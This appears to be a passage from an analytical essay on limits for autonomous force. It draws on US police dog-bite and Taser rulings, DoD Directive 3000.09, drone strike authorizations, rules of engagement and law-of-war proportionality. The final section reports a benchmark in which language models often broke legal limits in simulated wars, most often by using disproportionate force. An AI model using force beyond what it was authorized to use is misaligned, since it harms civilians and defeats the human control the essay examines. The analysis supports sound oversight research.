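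But a warning does not make the force that follows lawful. Richard Harrold, an amputee, broke into a Virginia car dealership in December 2021 and hid upstairs. Officers shouted at least six warnings about a dog. According to Harrold's complaint, Officer Lewis Hagen then found him curled up on the floor with his head down, gave no order, and set the dog on him. The trial court dismissed the suit because of the warnings. In *Harrold v. Hagen*, Judge King (2026) revived it because the earlier warnings did not settle whether police could use a dog against an unarmed man who was lying still. The dissenting judge stressed that Harrold had ignored repeated chances to come out, two of them shouted in the room where he was hiding. That is a fair point about the search, but it has little bearing on what Hagen needed to do once he could see Harrold.

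The release also rests on assumptions that can prove false almost immediately. Elfreich released Axel because he thought Jamie Becker was hiding in the house. Two seconds later he found Becker near the bottom of the stairs with his hands on his head. Becker's girlfriend was behind him, and Elfreich testified that he would not have released the dog if he had known she was there. A handler can notice another person and react, but a machine will detect one only if someone has listed "nobody else is in the building" as a condition of the release and given the machine a way to check it.

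### Failing to call the dog off

Courts often judge a continued bite separately from the decision to release the dog. In *Becker*, a magistrate judge gave Elfreich immunity for releasing the dog but let the claim about the continued bite proceed. Becker said he stood with his hands on his head while the dog, Axel, held his ankle. Elfreich pulled him down three steps, knelt on his back, and told him the dog would not let go until he was in handcuffs. The second bite tore out his calf. The Seventh Circuit held that a jury could find this force excessive even if the release was justified, because officers must reduce force as the threat decreases.

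The most similar Ninth Circuit case is *Rosenbaum v. City of San Jose* (2024), written by Judge Sanchez. Zachary Rosenbaum argued with officers from the top of a staircase for about six minutes and refused to come down. They warned him, then sent up a dog that bit his arm and dragged him onto his stomach. He said he had surrendered, and the video generally supported his account. One officer stood on his legs and another put a foot on his shoulder, while the dog kept biting for more than 20 seconds. The court held that police may not let a dog keep biting someone who has fully surrendered and is under their control, even if they have not yet handcuffed him.

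Judge Smith wrote two Fifth Circuit opinions on police dog bites that reached opposite results. In *Cooper v. Brown* (2016), he ruled against an officer whose dog held a drunk-driving suspect by the calf for one to two minutes. The officer could see that the man's hands were empty but didn't call off the dog until he had finished handcuffing him. The officer's own expert could think of no reason to leave the dog on once the man had rolled onto his stomach. In *Escobar v. Montee* (2018), Smith found nothing unlawful in a bite of about a minute. Israel Escobar had assaulted his wife and hidden in a backyard at night with a knife, and his mother had told police that they would have to kill him to catch him. Escobar said he dropped the knife and lay flat, but the knife stayed within his reach, and a reasonable officer could suspect that the surrender was a trick.

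Scott Hernandez drove into his garage to avoid a traffic stop in Arizona and refused to leave his car, despite 13 initial commands, an attempt to pull him out, pepper spray and at least five warnings about a dog. The dog then bit him for about 50 seconds while he held on to the headrest. According to *K9 Deployment and Bite Duration Were Proper*, a summary by former Utah police chief Wallentine, the Ninth Circuit granted the officers immunity in 2021 because Hernandez had not surrendered and the bite was not what kept him from obeying.

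The rulings on how long the dog held on compare as follows:

| Case | Circuit | Length of bite | Suspect during the bite | Ruling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Cameron* | Eighth, 2026 | About 15 seconds | On the ground, having just fled | Reasonable |
| *Rosenbaum* | Ninth, 2024 | Over 20 seconds after alleged surrender | Face down, held by officers | Jury could find it excessive; no immunity |
| *Ellis* | Ninth, 2025 | 25 to 41 seconds | Pushing the dog's head away | Jury could find it excessive; no immunity |
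| *Hernandez* | Ninth, 2021 | About 50 seconds | Refusing to leave the car | Immunity |
| *Escobar* | Fifth, 2018 | About one minute | Lying flat, knife within reach | Reasonable |
| *Cooper* | Fifth, 2016 | One to two minutes | Complying, hands visible | Excessive; no immunity |
| *Becker* | Seventh, 2016 | Up to three minutes, by a witness's estimate | Hands on head, then lying still | Jury could find it excessive; no immunity |

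The courts cared less about how long the force lasted than about whether the officer had a particular reason to doubt the surrender, so a designer cannot take a safe number of seconds from this table. A minute was lawful in Escobar's case, but 20 seconds may not have been in Rosenbaum's. In an earlier Ninth Circuit case, a dog held a man in dark woods for up to a minute while the deputy ran toward the screams. The court accepted that delay, largely because the deputy called the dog off as soon as he saw that the man was unarmed.

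The circuits disagree about whether the possibility of a hidden weapon can justify continued force. Gruender upheld the hold on Cameron until officers had handcuffed him, partly because he might have had something in his pockets, and police did later find a knife there. Manion rejected that kind of argument in Becker's case because any suspect might be armed and the officers had no evidence that Becker was. The facts explain some of the difference. Cameron had jumped off a roof moments earlier and was wanted for a murder five days old (a jury later acquitted him), while Becker's alleged crime was three weeks old and he was walking downstairs to give himself up. But an autonomous system needs one rule for suspects who might have a hidden weapon, and in the Seventh Circuit that possibility alone does not justify continued force.

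Officers sometimes treated a person's reaction to the bite as resistance, and a surrender detector could make the same mistake. Cooper was told to show his hands while they were on the dog's head. Redding ordered Ellis to let go of the dog and raise her hands while it was biting her left arm, and the court thought she could not physically comply. An electric shock can also lock a person's muscles, so if a robot keeps the current on until the person raises their hands, the shock itself may prevent them from doing so.

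### What an immunity ruling leaves undecided

An officer who wins on qualified immunity has not necessarily used lawful force. In *Escobar* the court ruled that the force was reasonable. *Hernandez* rests on immunity, so it doesn't establish that a 50-second bite is acceptable. In *Cameron* the court found the hold reasonable. The officer also pried the dog's jaws open with a stick, and on that issue he won only on immunity, because Cameron had cited no case about how to remove a dog. When a court denies immunity before trial, as with Rosenbaum and Becker, the plaintiff still has to prove the facts.

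Immunity may become easier to win. In *Zorn v. Linton*, the U.S. Supreme Court (2026) sided with a police officer who used a wristlock on a protester at the Vermont capitol, because earlier cases were not specific enough. The dissent in *Harrold* relied heavily on that decision. Robots are new, so almost no earlier case will have similar facts. But *Cooper* repeats a Fifth Circuit rule that officers don't get immunity merely because their means of applying excessive force are novel. A department cannot be sure which argument would prevail, and neither would settle whether the robot's force was lawful. It should therefore base the robot's limits on the rulings on reasonableness and ignore the chance of immunity.

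### Electric weapons and the five-second cycle

Electric weapons such as the Taser raise the same problem in smaller steps. On the standard police models, one trigger pull starts a five-second discharge, and the officer can pull again. In 2011 guidelines, the Police Executive Research Forum, a research group for police chiefs, and the US Justice Department advised officers to use one five-second discharge and then evaluate whether another is necessary. They also warned that more than 15 seconds of exposure in total, whether continuous or repeated, may increase the risk of serious injury or death.

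Part of the medical concern is that the current makes muscles contract hard, which can interfere with breathing and builds up acid in the blood. Many of the people involved are already exhausted, drugged or ill. A panel convened by the National Institute of Justice found no conclusive evidence that short exposures pose a high risk to healthy adults. Much less is known about long or repeated exposures, which preceded many of the deaths under review. Fifteen seconds is therefore a precaution rather than a measured safety threshold.

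Courts have judged shocks from the same encounter separately. In *Meyers v. Baltimore County* (2013), an officer shocked Ryan Meyers ten times, and Meyers died. The Fourth Circuit found the first three shocks reasonable because he was holding a baseball bat and had moved toward the officers. It held that the other seven were excessive. By then he had fallen and dropped the bat, and several officers were on top of him. The warehouse robot could face nearly the same sequence, since a man holding a metal bar may give it reason for one shock and, within seconds, no reason for a second.

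*Cyrus v. Town of Mukwonago*, a 2010 Seventh Circuit case, shows why the count needs a reliable record. The officer remembered using his Taser five or six times, but its internal computer had logged 12 trigger pulls. Some pulls may not have delivered a shock, so the court left the dispute for a jury. It also observed that hitting a resisting suspect once is different from hitting him ten times, and Manion later applied that remark to Axel's second bite. In *Harrold*, the Fourth Circuit likewise extended the *Meyers* rule from shocks to dog bites. Judges extend these rules from one instrument to another fairly readily, and they seem likely to extend them to robots.

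### From dogs to machines

The rulings support four rules for a machine that can use force after release:

1. Warn before release, in a way the person can hear and understand, and allow time to comply. Skip the warning only if giving it would itself create danger, or if there is no time for it.
2. Look for surrender continuously, and accept signs that a person can still give while the force is on, such as going limp or no longer reaching for a weapon.
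3. Stop when the person is under control, without waiting for handcuffs unless something specific suggests that the surrender is false.
4. Treat every further cycle as a new use of force that needs its own reason.

The third rule is stricter than *Cameron*. That court allowed the dog to hold on until officers had handcuffed the suspect, but the officers were already closing in, and the whole bite lasted 15 seconds. The yard robot can't handcuff anyone. If the guard needs three minutes to arrive, holding the man by electric shock until then would take 36 five-second cycles, or 12 times the 15-second exposure the guidelines warn about. The robot should use the shock only to end the threat, then back off and watch him.

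Because a robot can't be hurt, it can also safely treat more surrenders as genuine than an officer can, provided nobody is within the suspect's reach. In *Escobar*, by contrast, the police had to approach a man whose knife lay beside him.

Dogs and machines differ in ways that don't always favor the machine. A handler usually follows the dog and can see what it is doing, while a robot's operator may be miles away or may have lost the connection. But handlers can lose control too. Thor's handler was too far away to restrain him and could only keep shouting at him to come back. It took two seconds to pry Bero off. In *Dukeman v. Ste. Genevieve County*, Judge Erickson (2026) saw no sign that a dog would have obeyed a trooper from another agency. A machine could be built to obey a stop command from any officer present, and it can cut its current almost instantly. Courts have excused handlers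 who called a dog off a second or two late, but there is little reason to excuse the same delay in a machine.

A machine can also follow limits that nobody can teach a dog. Axel could not have learned to ignore people with their hands on their heads, or to let go after five seconds unless he had a new reason to bite. A department can give a robot both instructions, so leaving them out is a choice that dog handlers never had. But a robot with exact limits will still apply them wrongly if it misperceives the scene, for example by mistaking a man's phone for a knife.

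The larger difference is that a dog case normally involves two human decisions. Elfreich released Axel, and when he reached the stairs, he decided to let the dog keep biting. A judge could excuse the release because the decision on the stairs could still be challenged. If a robot has lost contact with its operator, no person can make that second decision. The person who authorizes the release is therefore also approving the robot's instructions for letting go, whether or not that person has seen them.

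## Fixing what one authorization covers

A commander who sends drones beyond radio range may not get to make a second decision, unlike a police handler, who can still call off a dog after seeing a surrender. The first authorization therefore has to contain the limits. Suppose a reconnaissance aircraft sees ten enemy tanks on a road at 14:00, heading for a bridge. At 14:20 a brigade commander approves a drone swarm against "the tank formation," and the drones leave at once on a ten-minute flight. The order doesn't specify how far the drones may follow the tanks, when they must give up, or whether they may also hit a fuel truck parked nearby.

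An authorization that settles such questions has seven entries. These are invented for the strike on the tanks:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Target | The ten tanks seen on the road at 14:00, and nothing else |
| Area | A box of 4 by 4 kilometres west of the bridge |
| Time | Attacks may start at 14:30 and must end by 14:45 |
| Purpose | Keep the tanks from reaching the bridge |
| Ceiling | One anti-tank charge per tank, and no attack on crew who have climbed out |
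| Expiry | 14:45, or earlier for any tank that nobody has seen for five minutes |
| Who may grant it | The brigade commander; the drone operator may narrow it but not widen it |

The time entry sets the period during which the approval is valid. The expiry entry also ends the approval before that period is over if the facts behind it are out of date.

Purpose is the hardest entry to give to a machine. If the tanks turn around and drive away from the bridge, the law of war still allows an attack on them, but the commander's reason for attacking no longer applies. A drone can't check a reason, so someone has to turn it into a rule the drone can apply, such as no longer targeting any tank that has moved away from the bridge for three minutes.

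### What Directive 3000.09 requires

The US Department of Defense directive on autonomy in weapons requires enough testing and training to give confidence that a weapon will complete its engagements within a timeframe and area "consistent with commander and operator intentions," and within other relevant constraints. A weapon that can't do so must end the engagement or get more input from an operator before continuing.

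This is a good default because running out of time or space never gives the weapon more freedom. But it depends heavily on what people wrote down. The directive sets no limit in minutes or kilometres, so if a commander gives no end time, the drones have none to exceed. The rule doesn't name severity or purpose either, so they count only if someone lists them among the "operational constraints."

The rule also allows the weapon to either stop or request human input. A drone that has lost its link can only stop, and the directive doesn't define how. The drone could circle, fly home or crash itself in a field, so the authorization should specify which.

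Another gap is that the person who answers the system may have less authority than the person who gave the approval. The directive calls for *operator* input and defines an operator as a person who operates a platform or weapon system. That person may be a sergeant at a screen, while the approval came from a brigade commander. If the sergeant's "continue" can add new targets, the sergeant has granted something that only the commander was supposed to grant. The last row of the table is meant to prevent this.

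### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive requires that weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force." In a 2018 paper quoted by the Congressional Research Service, the US government called "appropriate" a flexible term because the right level can differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and functions within one weapon. Judgment means human involvement in deciding how, when, where and why to use the weapon, not manual control of it. A commander can complete these decisions before launch.

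Officials sometimes describe the policy as stricter than it is. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, a Defense Department official said that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop." The directive does not require a human in the loop, and it sets out how to get a fully autonomous weapon approved.

The phrase is so vague that someone could claim almost any procedure satisfies it. The seven fields make that claim easier to test. A commander who approves an attack on ten known tanks in a box of 16 square kilometres for 15 minutes has something definite to judge, while one who approves attacks on "enemy armor in the sector" until tomorrow is mostly guessing about what the drones will meet. The Senate's draft defense bill would require appropriate human judgment when the military uses AI to plan attacks, but NOTUS reports that the bill doesn't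 spell out what that judgment would involve.

Commanders also can't count on a software supplier to provide a limit they left out, so the limit has to come from the chain of command. According to Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, the Pentagon took coercive action against the AI company Anthropic in February and March 2026, after the company refused to drop safeguards against using its models in fully autonomous weapons. In its June memorandum, the White House goes further and tells agencies to make sure that no company can disable or degrade an AI system that US forces depend on.

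The same memorandum ordered the update to the directive due in early September and a review every year after that. The Washington Examiner's *Trump's AI mandate*, an opinion piece from the week of the deadline, still treated the update as pending, and the January 2023 text remains the one to follow. A 2023 law requires the Pentagon to tell Congress's defense committees about any change within 30 days, so they may see a new version before the public does.

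### Approving the weapon before approving the strike

The commander's approval at 14:20 concerns one use of a weapon. For most autonomous weapons, senior Pentagon leaders must also approve the weapon itself, once before formal development and again before fielding. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second.

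Four groups of weapons skip this senior review:

- semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode;
- operator-supervised weapons that intercept sudden or massed attacks on bases with people in them, or on vehicles and ships with people aboard;
- operator-supervised weapons that defend deployed remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels;
- autonomous weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming.

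The last three may choose only materiel targets, meaning equipment and not people. The exceptions are easiest to justify for a ship under missile attack, because the crew has seconds to respond, the target is an object, and a supervisor can still switch the defense off. None of these conditions holds for a swarm hunting tanks across the countryside, and the directive bars commanders from moving an exempt weapon into such a role without senior approval.

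The leaders also have to review a system again if a new version's algorithms, missions, surroundings, targets or expected countermeasures differ so much that it falls outside what they approved. This resembles the limit on a single strike, since in both cases a new kind of target needs a new human decision.

Outsiders can't tell how often any of this happens. According to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023), a Pentagon spokesperson said in March 2019 that no weapon had yet needed the senior review. In August 2023 an official said the process had started under the new version, but wouldn't give details because they were classified.

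In cases of "urgent military need," the deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review. The waiver provision covers the review and its checklist but doesn't mention the separate rule that a weapon must stop or seek human input when it can't finish within its limits, so on a plain reading that rule still applies. Congress now requires notice of every waiver within 30 days. According to AGORA, a database of AI laws, the notice must include the reason, the weapon and the expected duration, which is more than the directive requires of the commander who launches the swarm.

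### The formation that scatters

By 14:30 the ten tanks have heard the drones or been warned, and have left the road to look for cover. Four have stayed together and two have driven off separately. A scout drone has kept these six in view the whole time, but nobody has watched the other four. An eleventh tank of the same model, from a different enemy unit, is parked behind a barn nearby.

The commander approved "the tank formation." Just Security, which raised this kind of case, finds it uncertain whether the swarm may now look for single tanks. There are at least three ways to read the approval, and they give very different answers:

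| Tanks at 14:30 | Approval covers the formation | Approval covers the ten tanks | Approval covers that model in the area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four together, in view throughout | Probably yes | Yes | Yes |
| Two apart, in view throughout | No | Yes | Yes |
| Four apart, lost from view | No | No, unless something identifies them | Yes |
| One from another unit | No | No | Yes |
| Total the swarm may attack | 4 | 6 | 11 |

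The directive rules out the third reading for a swarm fielded as semi-autonomous, because a model of tank is too general to count as a specific target group. The eleventh tank may well be a target under the law of war, since it belongs to the enemy, but no human chose it. A sensor that recognizes only the model may also select a friendly tank, because opposing armies sometimes use the same equipment.

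The text doesn't settle which of the other two readings is right. On the first, the commander picked a formation, which can no longer be attacked once it has dissolved. Just Security leans toward this reading, saying that a search for individual tanks would arguably break the chain of human judgment, even inside a bounded area. That worry is convincing for the four lost tanks but much less so for the two that the scout drone followed, because those are still the machines the commander chose, wherever they drive.

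The directive's treatment of "fire and forget" missiles supports the second reading. Some lock on to a target only after launch, but these still count as semi-autonomous if the crew's tactics maximize the likelihood that only targets an operator selected will be in the seeker's view when it switches on.

The area that could contain the lost tanks grows quickly after a sighting. A tank moving off-road at 20 kilometres an hour can be anywhere within 6.7 kilometres of where it was seen after 20 minutes, a circle of about 140 square kilometres. The sighting was already old when the commander approved the strike, and the ten-minute flight more than doubled the search area, to about 314 square kilometres by 14:30. With the five-minute expiry from the first table, the circle would never exceed 9 square kilometres.

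The swarm may therefore attack six tanks. For the other four it has to stop or ask.

A commander could fairly object that this lets the enemy defeat an attack just by scattering, and that four tanks may now reach the bridge. But the commander can ask in advance for a broader approval, such as "any tank of this model inside the box from 14:30 to 14:45", which would cover the lost tanks if they are still in the box. That approval would also make the swarm an autonomous weapon under the directive, so the Pentagon's leaders would have had to approve that use before the swarm was fielded. The commander would also need to know what else is in the box, including any civilians sheltering where the tanks went for cover.

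### Rules of engagement and a machine with nobody aboard

While the drones are flying to the road, a machine gun crew fires on one of them. The approval covers tanks, so the drone may not attack the gun unless another rule permits it.

For soldiers, that rule usually comes from the rules of engagement, which are orders from a military authority on when, where and against whom its forces may use force. They can be stricter than the law of war but can't permit what it forbids. They commonly let soldiers respond without asking first to a hostile act, such as incoming fire, and often to a clear sign of an imminent attack. The directive requires everyone who authorizes, directs or operates an autonomous weapon to follow the applicable rules of engagement.

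The usual reason for letting soldiers shoot back at once is that they could die while waiting for permission. A drone with nobody aboard can't die, so that reason doesn't apply to it, just as the yard robot had no right to defend itself against a metal bar. A state can still decide to protect its equipment by force, but then the permission to fire comes from the state's orders, and the machine may fire only to the extent that its written authorization allows.

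The directive's third exception covers weapons that protect deployed autonomous vehicles. It is broader in one respect than the exception for protecting people, because it isn't limited to sudden or massed attacks. But it only exempts a weapon from the senior review and doesn't authorize anyone to fire. It also requires that an operator supervise the weapon and that the target be materiel. The exception could cover an uncrewed boat that shoots down an incoming drone, but not a weapon that selects the machine gun crew as targets, because they are people. A small crewed boat is harder to classify because it is equipment with people aboard.

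A sensible default is for an uncrewed machine under attack to evade and report the attack without returning fire, even if it is destroyed. If commanders want it to return fire, they should authorize that separately, with its own target, area and ceiling. Otherwise an enemy could shoot at a drone to draw it into attacking something new.

A machine should also need a much stronger reason to act on apparent intent than on an actual attack. A fishing boat heading straight for an uncrewed vessel may be about to ram it, or the boat's crew may be curious or asleep. A warship's captain might have to guess, with lives at stake. An uncrewed vessel can turn away, and if that turns out to be a mistake, the navy loses a vessel with no one aboard.

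The one clear exception is when the vessel is shielding a ship with people aboard, because losing the vessel could expose them to the next attack. The permission should then be based on the danger to the ship and end when that danger ends.

### Authorizing by program and map cell

Michael Carey, who heads the American Society for AI, has proposed moving the human decision away from the individual target. In the Lieber Institute's *Beyond Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), he argues that the war in Ukraine has in practice ended the requirement that a person approve every lethal attack. That approval needs a radio link, time and an operator with attention to spare. Jamming and sheer numbers have removed all three from much of the front, and an operator who approves a machine's targets within seconds isn't really judging them.

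This overstates the case a little. Carey accepts that nobody can jam the link to a drone on a fiber-optic cable, and US policy never required approval of each attack. But the problem is real wherever links fail, and the proposal addresses it in two steps.

The commander first selects a program, which sets the kinds of target a drone may attack, the rules it applies and how much it may do alone. Warships with the Aegis defense system already work somewhat like this. The captain chooses how the system will treat each kind of threat, rather than approving every intercept.

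The commander then divides the map into cells, each with a risk level, a limit on autonomy and a time window. In a cell with no civilians or friendly forces, a drone with a high enough certified rating may attack a defined class of target by itself. In a cell with a hospital, only drones with a higher rating may decide alone, and the rest need direct human control. The drone carries the map, so it changes its behavior when it crosses a cell boundary or a time window closes, even under jamming. After that it drops to its most restrictive mode until someone loads a new approval.

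This way, area, time and expiry each have a definite value that somebody has to sign for. Carey mentions another idea, from the former British intelligence chief David Omand, in which commanders assign weights to the law-of-war checks and the machine finds the best balance. That seems worse for controlling escalation, because a valuable enough target can outweigh almost any caution, while a fixed limit applies whatever the target is worth.

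Changing a program in mid-flight needs a link, and the drones need autonomy because they lack links. Carey raises this problem only against programs, but it applies to the map too. Suppose staff mark a cell as empty for one hour from 09:00, and a village lies one kilometre from its edge. A person walking at 5 kilometres an hour can reach the cell in 12 minutes, and a car travelling at 60 kilometres an hour can reach it in one minute. If a family drives in at 09:10, headquarters may find out at once and still have no way to tell the drone, which will treat the cell as empty for 50 more minutes.

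Carey concedes that keeping the map right as the battle moves is "the real work." It would help to base the length of each window on how fast civilians could get in, which for this cell means minutes, and to let the map only restrict what the drone's sensors would allow. If the map marks a cell as empty but the drone's camera shows a family car there, the drone should hold fire.

Navigation drift is easier to handle, because engineers can estimate it. Without satellite signals, a drone works out its position from its own motion, and small errors add up. Carey would not certify a drone for a cell if its uncertainty is larger than the cell can tolerate. To see what that involves, take an invented drone that may be off by as much as 1 percent of the distance flown, and a cell one kilometre square:

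- After 20 kilometres it may be 200 metres off. To be sure it is inside, it has to stay 200 metres from every edge, which leaves 36 percent of the cell.
- After 50 kilometres it may be 500 metres off, and no part of the cell is safe to use.

A drone that qualified for a cell at launch may no longer qualify when it arrives after a detour. Before each attack, it should compare its current position uncertainty with the map rather than rely on a certificate alone. It also has to check the target's location, because a drone can hover inside an approved cell while the truck it is aiming at is in the next one, outside the hospital.

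### An area in which everything may be attacked

In the crudest area authorization, a human draws a box and lets machines attack whatever they find in it. This resembles Carey's map but leaves out the class of target and the level of risk, which set most of the limits on what the machines may do.

Conditions in Ukraine push in this direction. Carey cites the commander of Ukraine's drone forces, who describes a kill zone about 25 kilometres deep on each side of the front, where moving is close to suicidal. Ukraine also intends to move toward fully autonomous attacks. Neither fact shows that anyone has authorized machines to attack everything in the zone. But it is easy to slide from the fact that anyone who moves there will probably be attacked to the conclusion that attacking them is permitted. Attackers still have to distinguish soldiers from civilians, and the people in the zone may include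 residents who never left, medics, and soldiers trying to surrender.

Armies already use kill boxes, areas on a map that commanders open to fire for a set time so that units need less coordination with each other. This makes it quicker to attack a lawful target, but it doesn't make everything inside the box lawful to attack. A machine whose only test for choosing targets was whether they were inside the box would be closer to a minefield, except that the machine could move.

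Reports of weapons that choose their own targets are hard to confirm. Just Security reports that Ukrainian intelligence has described a Russian drone, the V2U, as able to find and attack targets without an operator. A 2021 UN report described Turkish-made Kargu-2 drones in Libya that operated without a data link to an operator and went after supply convoys and retreating fighters. The manufacturer disputes that the drones were autonomous. If the UN report is right, the fighters could not have surrendered to anyone able to call off the attack.

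### Whether one approval can suffice against people

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross, the humanitarian body that promotes the law of war, has called for a ban on autonomous weapons that target people and on those whose effects nobody can adequately predict. For other autonomous weapons, it wants human supervision and limits on the kinds of target and the duration, area and scale of use. Those limits largely overlap with the fields at the start of this section.

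The Congressional Research Service counts about 30 countries and 165 nongovernmental organizations that have called for a preemptive ban on lethal autonomous weapons. The United States doesn't support a ban, and argued in 2018 that automated identification and tracking can make strikes more accurate and so spare civilians. In line with this position, the directive doesn't forbid weapons that select people as targets, but they need the senior review because the exceptions for defense don't cover them. Under US policy, one authorization could therefore be enough for attacks on people if the Pentagon's leaders had already approved the weapon.

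The accuracy argument is serious, particularly for vehicles and buildings. It is weaker for people, because a soldier can drop a rifle, raise both hands and stop being a lawful target within a second, while a tank remains a tank for the whole flight. Artillery crews don't see surrenders either, as defenders of autonomy can reply, but a shell lands within a minute or two of the decision to fire, on a place that somebody chose. An hour-long search for "enemy soldiers" gives each of them far more time to surrender and relies on the machine to detect it.

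Diplomats have argued about this since 2014 under a UN convention on conventional weapons, where decisions need consensus. The UN had hoped for a binding treaty by 2026, but negotiators were still discussing draft text in 2025. Disagreement over how to define these weapons is a main reason for the slow progress, according to Just Security. The United States and Russia have both resisted binding rules. For now, a commander who wants to send an autonomous weapon against people must rely on the general law of war and whatever limits their own country has set.

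## Turning proportionality into limits a machine can keep

In the law of war, proportionality means comparing expected civilian harm with military advantage. The rules on self-defense and policing use the same word for different comparisons, so an instruction to "act proportionately" is too vague for a machine to follow until someone specifies which comparison to make.

### Three rules with one name

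The proportionality rule in Articles 51 and 57 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires an attacker to weigh expected civilian deaths, injuries and damage against the "concrete and direct military advantage anticipated." The United States never ratified the protocol, but *Autonomy and Precautions in the Law of Armed Conflict* (Jensen, 2020) treats the precautions in Article 57 as customary law that binds every state. The comparison depends on what the attacker could expect beforehand, so a strike can be lawful even if it kills civilians nobody could have known about, and one that harms no one by luck can still be unlawful.

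In self-defense, force must be necessary to stop an attack and in proportion to it. For a person, this means using no more force than the threat requires, while for a state it mostly concerns the scale of the whole response, such as whether a border raid justifies a month of bombing.

The best-known international standard for policing is the UN Basic Principles on the Use of Force and Firearms, which a UN congress adopted in 1990. Officers should try nonviolent means first. If they have to use force, it must match the seriousness of the offense and the lawful aim, and they may shoot to kill only when this is "strictly unavoidable" to protect life. The principles are not a treaty, and they are stricter than the US test from *Graham*, under which officers need not choose the least forceful option. They also treat necessity and proportionality as separate requirements. If shooting a shoplifter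 is the only way to stop an escape, the shot is necessary for the arrest but far out of proportion to the theft.

Suppose a man on the roof of an apartment block is firing a rifle at an aid convoy. A drone overhead carries one small missile, which would kill him and probably injure a resident in the flat below. The table shows whether the drone may fire if the man is an enemy soldier in a war, an attacker against whom the convoy's guards are defending themselves, or a suspect facing the police.

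| What the man does | Attack in war | Self-defense | Policing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fires at the convoy | Yes, unless the expected harm to the resident is excessive | Yes, if nothing milder would stop him, but the resident's injury needs its own justification | Only if strictly unavoidable to save a life, and with every effort to spare the resident |
| Puts the rifle down and eats | Yes, on the same condition | No | No |
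| Runs across an empty field without the rifle | Yes, and more easily than before | No | No, officers should arrest him |

The law of war even becomes more permissive when he runs, because he has left the resident behind. Harm to the man also doesn't count in the proportionality comparison for an attack in war, but it is central to the other two rules. A robot that moves between combat and checkpoint duty therefore needs a separate proportionality setting for each.

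### The duty to cancel or suspend

The resident might be out when the drone takes off and walk in a minute later. Article 57(2)(b) requires an attacker to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or has special protection, or that the civilian harm will be excessive.

Jensen ties this duty to the time before launch, because nobody can call back a shell or a thrown rock. But Jensen also writes that every autonomous weapon must be able to cancel or suspend an attack, based on evidence from outside or from its own sensors. The two statements are consistent if the duty ends at the last moment when anyone or anything can still stop the attack, which is the moment of firing for a shell and seconds before impact for a drone that can turn away.

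The wording supports this reading. Other parts of Article 57 apply to "those who plan or decide upon an attack," but the duty to cancel or suspend is not limited to them, and it makes little sense to suspend an attack that hasn't started. Article 57(1) also requires "constant care" to spare civilians throughout military operations. A duty that ended at takeoff would be hard to defend for a weapon like Israel's Harpy NG, which can circle for up to nine hours looking for enemy radars. Under such a rule, nobody would have to cancel or suspend the attack if a school bus parked next to the radar in the eighth hour.

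The words "becomes apparent" are a weak point, because little will become apparent to a drone with poor sensors and no link. The person who authorizes the flight therefore has to know what the drone can detect by itself and give it a rule for turning away.

### Whether the rules need human judgment

That rule has to define "excessive," and lawyers disagree about whether a machine may decide what is excessive. Jensen argues that Article 57 requires an analysis but doesn't say a person must do it. In Jensen's view, a weapon complies with the law if it does the analysis properly, and a state may not field one that can't. The standard should be the "best application possible," Jensen argues, even if no human could match it. The US Defense Department's general counsel argued similarly in 2019 that treaties on the law of war exist to protect civilians and that human control is only a means to that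 end.

Jensen borrows an example from the researcher Merel Ekelhof. A fighter pilot flies to a target but can't see it because of bad weather. A team that included a lawyer reviewed the target beforehand, the aircraft's computer suggests when to release the weapon, and the guidance system steers it. The pilot has done no legal analysis. In practice, the judgment that the law requires is already spread over many people, most of them far from the target.

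Heller (2023) adds that bias, fear and exhaustion distort soldiers' decisions in combat, so the careful human decision-maker assumed in this debate doesn't exist. Heller thinks autonomous weapons will eventually comply with the law better than soldiers do. *Bombs, Bots, and the Principle of Distinction* (2025) defends such weapons differently, arguing that the duty to distinguish civilians from fighters governs how people use weapons rather than the weapons themselves. On that view, using the same drone could be lawful over open sea and unlawful over a market.

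The International Committee of the Red Cross reads the rules as requiring "context-specific judgements" by the people who plan, decide on and carry out attacks. The main reason to agree is that lives and military advantage have no common unit. Someone who decides that three deaths are too many for one radar is expressing a value that no instrument can measure. The advantage also has to come from the attack in question, so destroying a bridge may bring a large advantage in the morning but very little once the enemy has crossed it.

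Jensen quotes the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who describes the same problem from an engineer's perspective. A machine learns from examples with precise labels, but "excessive" can hardly be labeled precisely if the law is vague by design. The vagueness leaves room for context and lets others challenge a commander's decision later.

Jensen's side can reply that a commander who decides before launch how much harm destroying a radar would justify has made the moral choice, and the drone only applies it. Defenders of human judgment can answer that this choice covers a whole class of attacks nobody has seen yet, while the law requires a judgment about each attack. They can also say that human failings don't prove that machines do better. A machine with a better average record than soldiers may still make a terrible mistake that any soldier would have caught. Jensen accepts that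 technology can't yet match human judgment, so the argument depends on weapons that may not exist.

Michael Carey's Lieber Institute article on map cells suggests a partial compromise. Carey points out that proportionality depends largely on place, because it turns on where the civilians are and what a strike there would achieve. A commander can therefore judge proportionality for a small area over a short period almost as concretely as for a single attack, provided that conditions in the area don't change.

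States have not settled the dispute. Jensen seems right that nothing in the text of Article 57 requires a human, but the other side is right that calling harm "excessive" is a value judgment. It makes sense to divide the work. A machine can estimate how many people are near a target, perhaps better than a tired soldier could. A person should decide how many injuries the target justifies, and each such decision should cover as narrow a class of attacks as possible. The machine may then use its estimate to call off an attack, but never to accept more harm than that person approved.

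### How AI models behave in simulated wars

Several recent studies have tested whether large language models, the technology behind chatbots, could be trusted with more than this. None put a model in charge of a real weapon, and newer models have since replaced the ones tested.

*WARBENCH* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine models 136 scenarios drawn from conflicts since 1945 and asked for a plan of action. Where a legal limit applied, compliance ranged from 31.0 percent for Llama-3.2-3B to 92.0 percent for Claude Opus 4.6. Disproportionate force was the most common violation, at 38 percent.

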